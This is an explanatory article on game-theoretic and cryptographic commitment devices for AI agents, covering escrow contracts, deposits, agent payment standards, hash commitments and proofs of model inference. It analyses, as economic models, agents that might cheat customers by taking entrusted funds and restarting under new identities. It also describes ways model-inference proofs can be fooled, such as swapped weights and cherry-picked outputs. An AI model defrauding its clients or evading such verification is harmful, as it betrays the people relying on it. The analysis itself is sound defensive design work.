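# Cryptographic and smart-contract commitment devices for AI agents

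## Commitment, prediction and the basic tools

A commitment device is an advance arrangement that removes some of an agent's later options or attaches a penalty to them. For example, a general may burn his boats to rule out retreat, or a house buyer may place the price in a solicitor's account before the sale. For software agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks such as buying goods or hiring other programs), engineers build these devices from deposits, contracts that run as code, and cryptographic evidence of what an agent has fixed beforehand. Sun, Crapis and colleagues point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such cryptographic devices already coordinate algorithmic agents whose opponents have strong financial reasons to cheat.

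Interest in these devices comes largely from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Social scientists have long considered the inability to make credible promises a main cause of failed cooperation between rational parties, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) applied this explanation to machines. A separate literature in philosophy describes agents that cooperate without a commitment device because one can predict the other. Software agents can combine commitment and prediction. An agent can lock up money in a contract, and its counterpart can sometimes copy the agent and run the copy in advance.

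### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, which New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* also uses. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

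If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns nothing. Defection earns more either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Since the other player faces the same payoffs, both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

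Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 while studying play without binding agreements. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. Flood and Dresher's test subjects played the game 100 times in a row, and John Nash objected that behaviour in a long series shows little about what is rational in a single round. Cooperation is harder to achieve in a single round because the players have no later round in which to punish a defector.

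Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who promises to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players already know everything relevant, so, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, better understanding or communication would not change the result. A commitment device could change it, either by altering the payoffs with a penalty (a "soft" commitment) or by removing an option (a "hard" one). The result also depends on what the player commits to. If a player irrevocably commits to cooperate whatever happens, the other will defect and take 5 points, leaving the first with nothing. If the first player instead commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other can earn 3 points by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

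### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The philosophical literature starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb formulated and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Earlier, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box contains.

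Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. An agent that follows it takes both boxes. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking that box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The act cannot influence the prediction, so *p* is the same in both sums, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, because taking one box would be a good sign but would not bring about anything good.

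*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. The paper compares the agent and predictor in Newcomb's problem to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither influences the other. The predictor made her forecast by modelling how the agent decides, so the agent should not treat that forecast as fixed while it compares its options. If she is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box. By the same arithmetic, it would take one box with any predictor who is more than 50.05% accurate.

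In Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, a mere correlation between a choice and an outcome does not give an agent reason to choose differently. They contrast the predictor with an imaginary bodily lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. The lesion does not model anyone's choice, so an agent that follows their theory smokes if it likes smoking, as a causal decision theorist would.

The two camps still disagree. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because one-boxers get rich but each could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act rather than a style of reasoning, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise, in which a rational person should cultivate a disposition to take one box before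 the prediction is made, even if taking one box is irrational at the time of the choice.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma amounts to two Newcomb problems side by side, in which the other player's move takes the place of the opaque box. When two players reason in exactly the same way and know it, an agent that follows functional decision theory compares 3 points for joint cooperation with 1 point for joint defection, and cooperates. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the other player's move as given, finds that defecting scores higher whatever that move is, and defects.

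### Locked money and predicted choices

A causal commitment changes an agent's later options or payoffs, and others respond to seeing the commitment. In predictor-dependent reasoning, an agent chooses an act because others have predicted, simulated or mirrored its choice, although the act cannot affect what they have already done.

A seller agent offers a data file to a buyer agent. The buyer decides whether to pay, and the seller must then send or withhold the file without knowing whether the buyer has paid. Suppose first that the seller has placed a deposit, larger than anything it could save by withholding the file, in a program that both agents can inspect. If the file does not arrive, the program gives the deposit to the buyer. The buyer sees this and pays. The seller sends the file because withholding it would now cost money, which it can work out using only causal decision theory.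 The buyer doesn't need to know how the seller reasons, except that the seller prefers more money to less.

Without the deposit, a buyer that has a copy of the seller's software can run it on the same order and pay only if the copy sends the file. By the time the real seller acts, the buyer has already decided whether to pay. A seller that follows causal decision theory reasons that sending the file cannot change that decision, so it withholds the file. The copy reasoned the same way, so the buyer did not pay. A seller that follows functional decision theory treats its own choice and the copy's as a single choice, so it sends the file and gets paid.

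The deposit protects the buyer only if the program can check whether the file arrived and the seller's owner cannot take the money back. Predicting the seller's behavior from a copy protects the buyer only if the copy matches the software that later acts and the seller cannot distinguish a test from a real order.

Yudkowsky and Soares remark that in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, because the commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box. The commitment device would produce the same choice that functional decision theory reaches through reasoning, although how far such devices can substitute for that reasoning is disputed.

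### Why reputation and lawsuits may bind agents weakly

People keep most agreements without locking up any money, since a breach can bring a lawsuit or damage their reputation. Both sanctions require a party who persists and whom others can find. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities. The same model can also run as many separate instances, each with its own user, memory and history. An operator can start a hundred of them, restart one from a saved state that holds no record of a promise, or shut one down on the day it is due to perform. Chan and colleagues point out that even if an agent's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) are changed so that it keeps its commitments, the user can still switch it off.

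Reputation can fail to keep an agent honest, a problem that *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses as an investment decision. In its model, a good and well-established record attracts business. At each point the agent can work honestly and keep its record, or take part of the value customers have entrusted to it and restart with a damaged or new identity. Honesty pays only while the future income the agent would lose by cheating, plus the cost of restarting, exceeds what it could take. A better reputation raises the future income at stake but also puts larger sums within reach, so it can strengthen the incentive to cheat as well as the incentive to be honest. Deposits favour honesty but make honest work more expensive. The model shows when cheating would pay, but does not measure how often agents cheat.

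Many AI agents act for a person or company that a court can reach, so smart contracts are not the only way to enforce their commitments. *The Agent Economy (2026)* goes too far in arguing that they are, on the grounds that no one can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it in any meaningful way. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent's acts to a legal entity such as the person or company it acts for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood (2025)* considers rules under which new agents inherit the collective reputation of their creators, or under which a sanctioned operator may create new agents only on probation. Arrangements like these need an institution to run them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, or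 several organisations share agreed rules, from open environments with no central authority. Commitment devices have the most institutional enforcement to replace in open environments.

### Leskelä's taxonomy of commitment mechanisms

Contracts and deposits are only some of the ways AI agents could make commitments. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how advanced AI systems might make themselves credible to one another, and defines commitment ability as any capacity to give others an accurate picture of one's future behaviour. Agents with transparent architectures could inspect each other's code, though systems built like present neural networks may be too opaque for that. A central arbitrator with far more computing power could vet everyone's intentions, though this might use more resources than the agents would gain from trade. In a decentralised network,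 agents that already trust each other could vouch for strangers. Strategic delegation hands the bargaining to an agent with different incentives, which helps only if outsiders can verify the delegate. Repetition and the threat of punishment support promises while stakes are low, but if the stakes rise, an agent may gain more from a single betrayal than from all future dealings. Automated mechanisms respond to events in a fixed and visible way, like the Soviet systems that could reportedly retaliate on sensor input alone. Deposits and smart contracts fit best in this last category. Leskelä thinks the simplicity of such mechanisms makes them easy to understand, but she doubts that they could represent most interesting agreements and considers them better suited to destructive threats than to complex trade.

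### Blockchains, signatures, smart contracts and oracles

An automated mechanism between two strangers needs to run somewhere that neither controls, such as a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, adding entries in batches according to shared rules. Each batch includes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone rewriting an old entry would have to rebuild every later batch and get the other computers to accept the result. Gatta and colleagues identify three features that matter for agents: software can make payments, the history is public, and anyone can create a new identity without permission. The freedom to create identities also makes the public history much less useful as a record of misconduct, because an agent with a bad record can open another account.

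A digital signature shows which key authorised a transaction. The account holder has a secret private key and a matching public key. Signing a message with the private key produces a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and that no one has altered the message since. The check does not show whether an agent or its owner used the key, or guarantee that the signer will do what the message promises.

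That assurance has to come from a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by rules its parties cannot change alone. In an example from Chan and colleagues, agent A commits to paying agent B under certain conditions by writing the conditions into a smart contract on the blockchain, where B can verify them. If A has also put the money in, switching A off does not cancel the payment. Smart contracts are commonly used for escrow, in which a third party or a program holds assets and releases them only when stated conditions are met. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, sets out escrow for agents' jobs. A client funds a task, a provider submits work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client.

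The evaluator is needed because a smart contract has no direct access to the world outside the blockchain. It can register that an account sent 50 coins by noon, but not that a translation is accurate or, in an example from Chan and colleagues, that a building looks the way the agreement requires. An oracle is a service that reports such outside facts to a smart contract. The contract acts on the report whether or not it is true, so the parties have to trust the oracle about the same facts they were unwilling to trust each other about.

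## How escrow and deposits make a breach unprofitable

An escrow contract for a sale can hold the price, which the buyer pays in before delivery so that the seller can see the money is there. Either side may also put up a deposit, which it forfeits if it breaches. Holding the price alone stops a seller from taking the money and disappearing, because the seller isn't paid until it delivers. But without a deposit, a seller that abandons the job loses only that payment, so it may leave as soon as a better job turns up.

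### The life of an escrow contract

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a contract for selling a digital file in which both sides pay deposits and no third party is involved. The seller first publishes a contract that states the price and a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that anyone holding the file can recompute), and pays its deposit. If the buyer never joins, the seller's deposit stays locked, so the contract should let the seller cancel until the buyer joins. The seller could also publish the hash of a worthless file. The design avoids this problem by assuming that the buyer already knows the hash of the right one.

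The buyer then funds the contract with the price and a deposit of its own. The seller delivers the file outside the blockchain, encrypted for the buyer and signed with the seller's key. The seller can still cheat by sending the wrong file or meaningless data, and the buyer can cheat at the next step by complaining about a good file.

To complain, the buyer must submit the seller's signed message, and the contract recomputes the hash. If the hashes differ, the buyer gets back the payment and its deposit, and the seller loses its deposit. If they match, the seller receives the payment and the buyer loses its deposit. If the buyer submits garbage, the contract cannot determine which side produced it, so it destroys the payment and both deposits. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that, for any deposits above zero, honest trading is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair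 of plans in which neither party can gain by deviating at any stage.

Their contract sets no deadline for the buyer's answer, so if the buyer never answers, the price and both deposits stay locked permanently. The loss of its own deposit deters a buyer who only wants money, but the proof does not cover a buyer who will accept a loss to hurt the seller. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), which uses an escrow contract to test a method of proving contract code correct, has the same problem. Each side locks up twice the price, and the contract releases the money only when the buyer confirms receipt, which the paper assumes the buyer will do.

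A timeout releases the escrowed money but has to favour one side. If it pays the seller, a seller can send nothing and hope that the buyer's agent is offline. If it refunds the buyer, a buyer can take the goods and never confirm receipt. The contract in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) rules against whichever party fails to respond. It treats the goods as received if the buyer stays silent, and as never sent if the seller ignores a complaint. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a client whose job expires gets a refund, so a provider depends on the evaluator to approve its work before the deadline.

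Schwartzbach's contract covers physical goods and services, where complaints can't be settled by checking a hash. A buyer who claims that nothing arrived must stake a wager. The seller either matches it or gives up the price. If the seller matches it, an arbiter decides the dispute. The winner takes the price and its own wager back, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter. Let *x* be the price and *γ* the probability that the arbiter rules for the wrong party. The wager must exceed *xγ*/(1 − *γ*), or a dishonest seller would contest true complaints. It must stay below *x*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*, or an honest seller would not risk a wrong ruling to contest false ones. For a price of 100 and an error rate of 10%, any wager between about 11 and 900 works. At 40% the range shrinks to between about 67 and 150, and at 50% no wager works.

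When the seller runs its own booking or stock system, the escrow's deadlines must be coordinated with that system. Otherwise, an airline might issue a ticket just before the escrow expires, and the buyer could then reclaim the money and keep the ticket. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes that the deadline for issuing the ticket come first, then the expiry of the escrow, then the expiry of the seat reservation. The gap between the first two must be long enough for the payment to become final on the blockchain, which takes under five minutes with the paper's suggested settings. An operator submits the evidence of delivery and triggers payment. If the operator is too slow, the seller has issued a ticket and received nothing, and the protocol makes the operator cover the loss. The operator could also release the money without delivery, in which case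 the buyer has to challenge the release and seek a refund.

When a refund is due after escrow has released the payment, the buyer again faces a risk that escrow had removed, because the seller may have withdrawn the money. The protocol draws refunds first from the seller's account, then from reserves and delayed payouts, and finally from the operator's own pool. To limit what a failing seller can cost that pool, the operator caps each seller's outstanding refundable sales and counts every offer against the cap as soon as it is issued. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 outstanding under a $100,000 cap could issue a hundred $1,000 offers at once and end up with $190,000 outstanding. Mohammadkhani and his co-authors work for XDC AI, which would operate such a system, and they have published a specification without measurements from a running system.

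### How large the deposit must be

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large a deposit must be. Suppose each player deposits an amount *d* with a program that can read both moves. The program returns a cooperator's deposit and destroys a defector's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *d* |
| **Defect** | 5 − *d*, 0 | 1 − *d*, 1 − *d* |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − *d*, so cooperating is better when *d* exceeds 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1 − *d*, so cooperating is better when *d* exceeds 1. Cooperation therefore strictly dominates when *d* exceeds 2. The deposit has to exceed the largest gain from defecting, which may be much less than the value of the whole trade. When both players cooperate, they get their deposits back and pay only fees and the cost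 of leaving the money idle.

A deposit that is too small can change the players' incentives without making mutual cooperation an equilibrium. With *d* = 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5, still more than the 3 from cooperating, while defecting against a defector earns −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Each player now does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one player exploits the other.

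### Why the contract should bind both or neither

Suppose *d* exceeds 2 but each signature binds only the player who gives it. A player who signs alone has committed to cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each player gets 3 if both sign and 1 if neither does. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, with "sign" in place of "cooperate", so neither player signs.

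The contract avoids this if it takes effect only when both players have signed, and otherwise returns any deposit and leaves them in the original game. A player then earns 3 by signing and 1 by refusing if the other player signs, and 1 either way if the other refuses. Signing is never worse than refusing and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance.

Signing is only weakly dominant, so a player who is certain that the other will refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Mutual refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, and even a small signing fee would give that player a reason to refuse. On a blockchain, one deposit always arrives before the other, so the program has to hold the first and return it if the second does not arrive in time, much as Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari let a seller cancel before a buyer appears.

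### When the program makes mistakes

A program that learns of a breach from an oracle or an arbiter will miss some breaches and punish some honest players. Suppose that it catches a defector with probability *q* and wrongly punishes a cooperator with probability *f*. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 − *fd* and defecting is worth 5 − *qd*. Cooperation is better when

*d* > 2/(*q* − *f*).

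Against a defector, the condition is *d* > 1/(*q* − *f*), which holds whenever the first condition does. With *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the deposit must exceed 2/0.85, or about 2.35. With *q* = 0.5 and the same *f*, it must exceed about 4.44. If the program punishes honest players as often as defectors, no deposit is large enough.

Wrongful punishment also reduces the contract's value to honest players. At a deposit of 2.35 and *f* = 0.05, each cooperator expects to lose about 0.12 points and keep about 2.88, which is still far more than the 1 point from mutual defection. But with *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, the deposit must exceed 5, and each cooperator expects to lose at least 2.5 of its 3 points. Cooperation would be dominant under this contract, but nobody would want to sign it because mutual defection would leave them better off. With the smallest deposit that works, signing is better than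 mutual defection only if *q* is more than twice *f*.

*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) studies the general problem, in which a mechanism infers with some probability what happened in an arbitrary finite game. The payments needed grow in proportion to the intended level of security. Likewise, making defection worse than cooperation by at least a margin *m* in the prisoner's dilemma requires a deposit of at least (2 + *m*)/(*q* − *f*). A margin of 1 point raises the minimum deposit in the example from 2.35 to about 3.53. Designers may want a margin because the payoffs can omit some of an agent's reasons to defect, such as a bribe from a competitor.

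### Destroying the deposit, paying the victim or sharing rewards

Destroying a defector's deposit deters defection but leaves a player who cooperates while the other defects with nothing. The program could instead pay the deposit, *d*, to that player. Cooperation still dominates when *d* exceeds 2. Errors also cost honest players less, because each is as likely to receive a wrongful penalty as to pay one, so the two cancel out on average.

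Paying the victim gives each party an interest in seeing the other convicted. If *d* exceeds 3, a victim is better off than a player in a successful trade, so a player who can influence the evidence has a reason to invent a breach. The effect appears in Schwartzbach's wager contract. With a price of 100 and an arbiter who errs 10% of the time, a wager of 100 makes honesty more profitable than cheating by at least 80. If the winner also collects the loser's wager, the wager must rise to 112.5 to keep the same margin, because false complaints are more attractive. If the contract keeps both wagers, a wager of 50 is enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating, but the margin falls to 40.

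Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) replace the penalty with a commitment, made before the game, to share rewards. If each of two players keeps a proportion *s* of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, each ends up with *s* times its own reward plus (1 − *s*) times the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator earns 5*s*, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when *s* is below 3/5. Cooperating against a defector earns 5(1 − *s*), which is more than the 1 from mutual defection when *s* is below 4/5. Cooperation therefore dominates once each player gives away more than two fifths of its reward. Willis and colleagues call the limiting value of *s*, here 3/5, the game's symmetrical self-interest level. In their own version of the dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5 before sharing, so players can keep up to 3/4.

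The table compares the three arrangements, with a deposit of 2.5 points or an equal split of rewards.

| | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Deposit destroyed** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Deposit paid to the other player** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Half of each reward shared** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

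At these values, paying the victim and sharing rewards give identical results, but a deposit requires a finding about who defected, while sharing requires an accurate record of what each player earned. Sharing suits agents whose income already passes through the contract, and fails if an agent can collect part of its reward elsewhere. It also needs no money up front, since the payments come out of later earnings.

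With more than two players, how much of its reward each can keep can depend on who shares with whom. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. If all must share equally with everyone, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation it depends on, it can keep 3/4. They give an algorithm for finding the arrangement that lets players keep the most, which they call a minimal reward transfer. When each player's cooperation benefits both of the others equally, choosing whom to share with does not raise the 3/5 limit.

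### AESP: signed terms without the money

Agent payment systems often separate the signing of terms from the holding of money. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) presents the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, which lets agents make deals within limits their human owners set. When two agents agree on a sale, they fill in a record with nine fields: the buyer's address, the seller's address, the item, the price, the currency, a delivery deadline, an arbitrator, whether the deal requires escrow, and a random number. Both sign it using EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for signing structured data, so a smart contract can check which terms each accepted.

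Before an agent's software signs a payment, it compares the price and currency with the owner's policy. Eight checks cover things such as payment size, time of day, approved recipients and remaining budget, and any payment that fails a check goes to the owner for review. This protects the owner only if the agent cannot reach the signing key any other way, which Wang states as an assumption about deployment.

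A record moves from draft to proposed, and the buyer and seller then sign it before it goes through escrow, delivery and completion. A dispute can arise at the escrow or delivery stage. The record can also be cancelled at any point before escrow, even after both agents have signed. The signatures therefore prove what the agents agreed to, but backing out becomes costly only once money enters escrow. Wang leaves this step to a separate contract, since AESP "does not implement escrow or fund transfers". The owner's emergency freeze stops the agent from signing anything further but cannot recall money already in escrow.

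None of the nine fields specifies a deposit. Wang considers the protocol compatible with two-sided deposits like those of Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, but the escrow contract would have to add them. The code passes 208 tests, but Wang has not yet reported results on the main security claim, that the checks block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or delaying no more than 5% of legitimate ones.

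### Which payment standards hold money against conditions

Coinbase introduced x402, a widely used payment protocol for agents, in May 2025. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a web server answers a request with a price, the agent returns a signed payment, and an intermediary checks the signature and balance before settling the payment on a blockchain. The server may start work before settlement finishes. *A402* (2026) points out that a provider who works before the payment is final may go unpaid, and a buyer who pays before seeing the result may receive nothing. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) calls x402 "a payment-execution protocol, not an escrow standard".

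In one version of x402, the buyer deposits a balance once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later cashes many vouchers together. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, offers similar sessions. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged it the most operationally mature of the agent payment protocols they surveyed in early 2026. In both systems the money moves on the buyer's signature, so the deposit assures the seller that funds exist without guaranteeing delivery to the buyer.

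Other standards deal with permission or messages. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user authorised, what the agent chose and what it paid. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, standardises checkout messages and leaves holds and refunds to a conventional payment processor. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the records of ERC-8004's deployed contracts on three blockchains and found registries of agents' identities and reputations, not the interface for holding and transferring tokens that Mao and colleagues describe. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running in May 2026. The reputation registry is a poor substitute for a deposit, because faking or ruining a reputation on Ethereum cost a median of 5.5 cents.

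Another group of standards provides conditional escrow. In the Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify released in 2025, an operator pays the seller or returns the money, and the buyer can reclaim it without the operator once the hold expires. An extension called x402r adds this escrow to x402. In the Agent Commerce Protocol from the agent platform Virtuals, evaluator agents assess the work before the money moves. ERC-8183 builds on experience with that protocol.

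| Standard | Main function | What releases the money |
|---|---|---|
| **x402, single payments** | Moves money | The buyer's signature |
| **x402 batches, Machine Payments Protocol sessions** | Holds a prepaid balance | The buyer's signed vouchers |
| **AP2** | Records consent | Holds no money |
| **Stripe and OpenAI's protocol** | Passes checkout messages | A payment processor, off the blockchain |
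| **ERC-8004** | Records identity and reputation | Holds no money |
| **AESP** | Records signed terms | A separate escrow contract |
| **Commerce Payments Protocol, x402r** | Holds the price | The operator, or the buyer after expiry |
| **Virtuals' protocol, ERC-8183** | Holds the price | An evaluator's decision |
| **Agentic Settlement Protocol (design only)** | Holds the price | The operator, usually with evidence of delivery |

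Several of these were still drafts or tied to one platform when Mao and colleagues reviewed them, and the exchange OKX had announced a protocol but not yet released its escrow and dispute features. The standards that do impose conditions mainly hold the buyer's payment, so a seller that walks away loses the sale but no deposit, unless someone adds one. ERC-8183 allows a deposit to be added through optional contracts, and the reserve that the Agentic Settlement Protocol withholds from a seller's earlier sales partly serves as one. Under most of these standards, payment is also released only after an operator or evaluator judges whether the seller did the work well.

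## Proving what an agent has fixed and checking each action

Cryptography can replace part of an evaluator's judgement with evidence that anyone can check. An agent can prove that it fixed a message before seeing anyone else's, or that a particular model produced an answer. A processor can report which program it is running. This evidence covers the past and the present, so controlling what an agent does next requires someone to check its actions before they take effect. A design published in October 2026 requires a mathematical proof with every action.

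### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment is a short published value that fixes a message without revealing it and lets others check the message later. The value is a hash, like the one that identifies the file in Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow contract. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a message from its hash or to find two messages with the same hash. Suppose an agent wants to bid 80 euros for a dataset in a sealed-bid auction.

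1. The agent chooses its bid, 80.
2. It draws a long random number *r* and keeps it secret.
3. It computes *h*, the hash of *r* and 80 together, and publishes *h*.
4. When bidding has closed, it reveals *r* and 80.
5. The others hash the revealed *r* and 80 and check that the result equals *h*.

The commitment is hiding if *h* gives the other bidders no useful information about the bid. This depends on the random number, because without it a rival could hash every whole number from 1 to 10,000 and see which result matched *h*. The commitment is binding if the agent cannot find a different bid and random number that produce the same *h*. A rival could still copy *h*, wait for the agent to reveal, and then reveal the same bid as its own, so the hashed message should also include the bidder's address.

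Neither property forces the agent to reveal anything. Suppose the highest revealed bid wins an auction and the winner pays its bid. The agent uses five accounts to commit to bids of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and its only rival then reveals a bid of 55. The agent would pay 80 if it revealed all five bids, but it can withhold the bids of 70 and 80 and win with 60.

Revealing a bid does not make the agent pay it either. Escrow can solve both problems, but an escrow of 80 euros would disclose a bid of 80. If the auction allows bids of up to 100 euros, the contract could require 100 euros in escrow with every commitment. It takes the price from the winner's escrow, refunds everyone else who reveals, and keeps all 100 euros from any account that does not. Hiding the bids of 70 and 80 would then save the agent 20 euros but forfeit 200 euros in escrow.

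A hash commitment by itself does not change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. If two agents publish hashes of their moves before revealing them, neither can react to the other's choice. The payoffs are unchanged, so each agent commits to defecting. To encourage cooperation, a commitment has to be visible to the other agent before that agent moves, but a hash commitment hides its content.

An agent can also commit to something much larger than a bid, such as a model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the owner can later open such a commitment only at chosen positions. One method is a Merkle tree. The owner cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To open one piece out of a million, the owner reveals the piece and about 20 neighbouring hashes, from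 which anyone can recompute the published hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A company that sells access to a secret model can publish a commitment to the model's weights and return each answer with a proof that those weights produce it from the customer's input. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's calculation one layer at a time, and the customer also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

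To make such a proof, the provider first rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. A protocol called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short polynomial. A prover that claimed a false total would almost certainly fail, because its answers would have to stay consistent with random numbers it could not predict. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

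The proof shows only that these equations hold. Xia and her co-authors found that a reworked version of zkLLM, a prover for large language models, still accepted a proof after they changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weight values to the claim. They also point out that, even with a correct proof, a provider can keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters but choose weights that make the model behave like a much smaller one. A provider that chooses the random numbers the model uses to pick its words can also run the model many times and prove only the answer it prefers. A proof that a seller's model answered "send the file" does not show that anyone sent it.

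### What it costs to prove an answer

Proving a calculation takes far longer than running it. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). That estimate assumed a separate proof of about 13 minutes for each token. Newer provers handle a whole generated text at once, which avoids proving the same context repeatedly. The table gives performance figures that Xia and colleagues collected from the developers of four systems, who used different hardware and security settings.

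| System | Model and task | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | 13 billion parameters, reading 2,048 tokens once | 803 seconds |
| **zkAgent** | GPT-2, generating text | About 0.3 seconds per token |
| **DeepProve** | Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, generating text | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| **Attestable** | Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

At DeepProve's speed, if an agent generates 2,000 tokens before deciding on a trade, proving them would take about 23 minutes, even with a model far smaller than the leading ones. Attestable's figure would make proofs fast enough for live use with a much larger model, but it comes from a company blog post that nobody has peer-reviewed. When Xia and colleagues ran some of the provers themselves, zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain calculation for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Checking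 a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, so the party making the claim does almost all of the computation.

A provider can save time by proving only part of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model, with a protocol that commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only some of them. The customer checks those in about 12 milliseconds. The protocol's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and it exposes part of the calculation.

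### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is signed evidence from a processor about which software it is running. It comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program it expects. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), this gives the customer evidence that the machine started with the approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, how recent the customer's list of approved software is, and how far the customer trusts the manufacturer.

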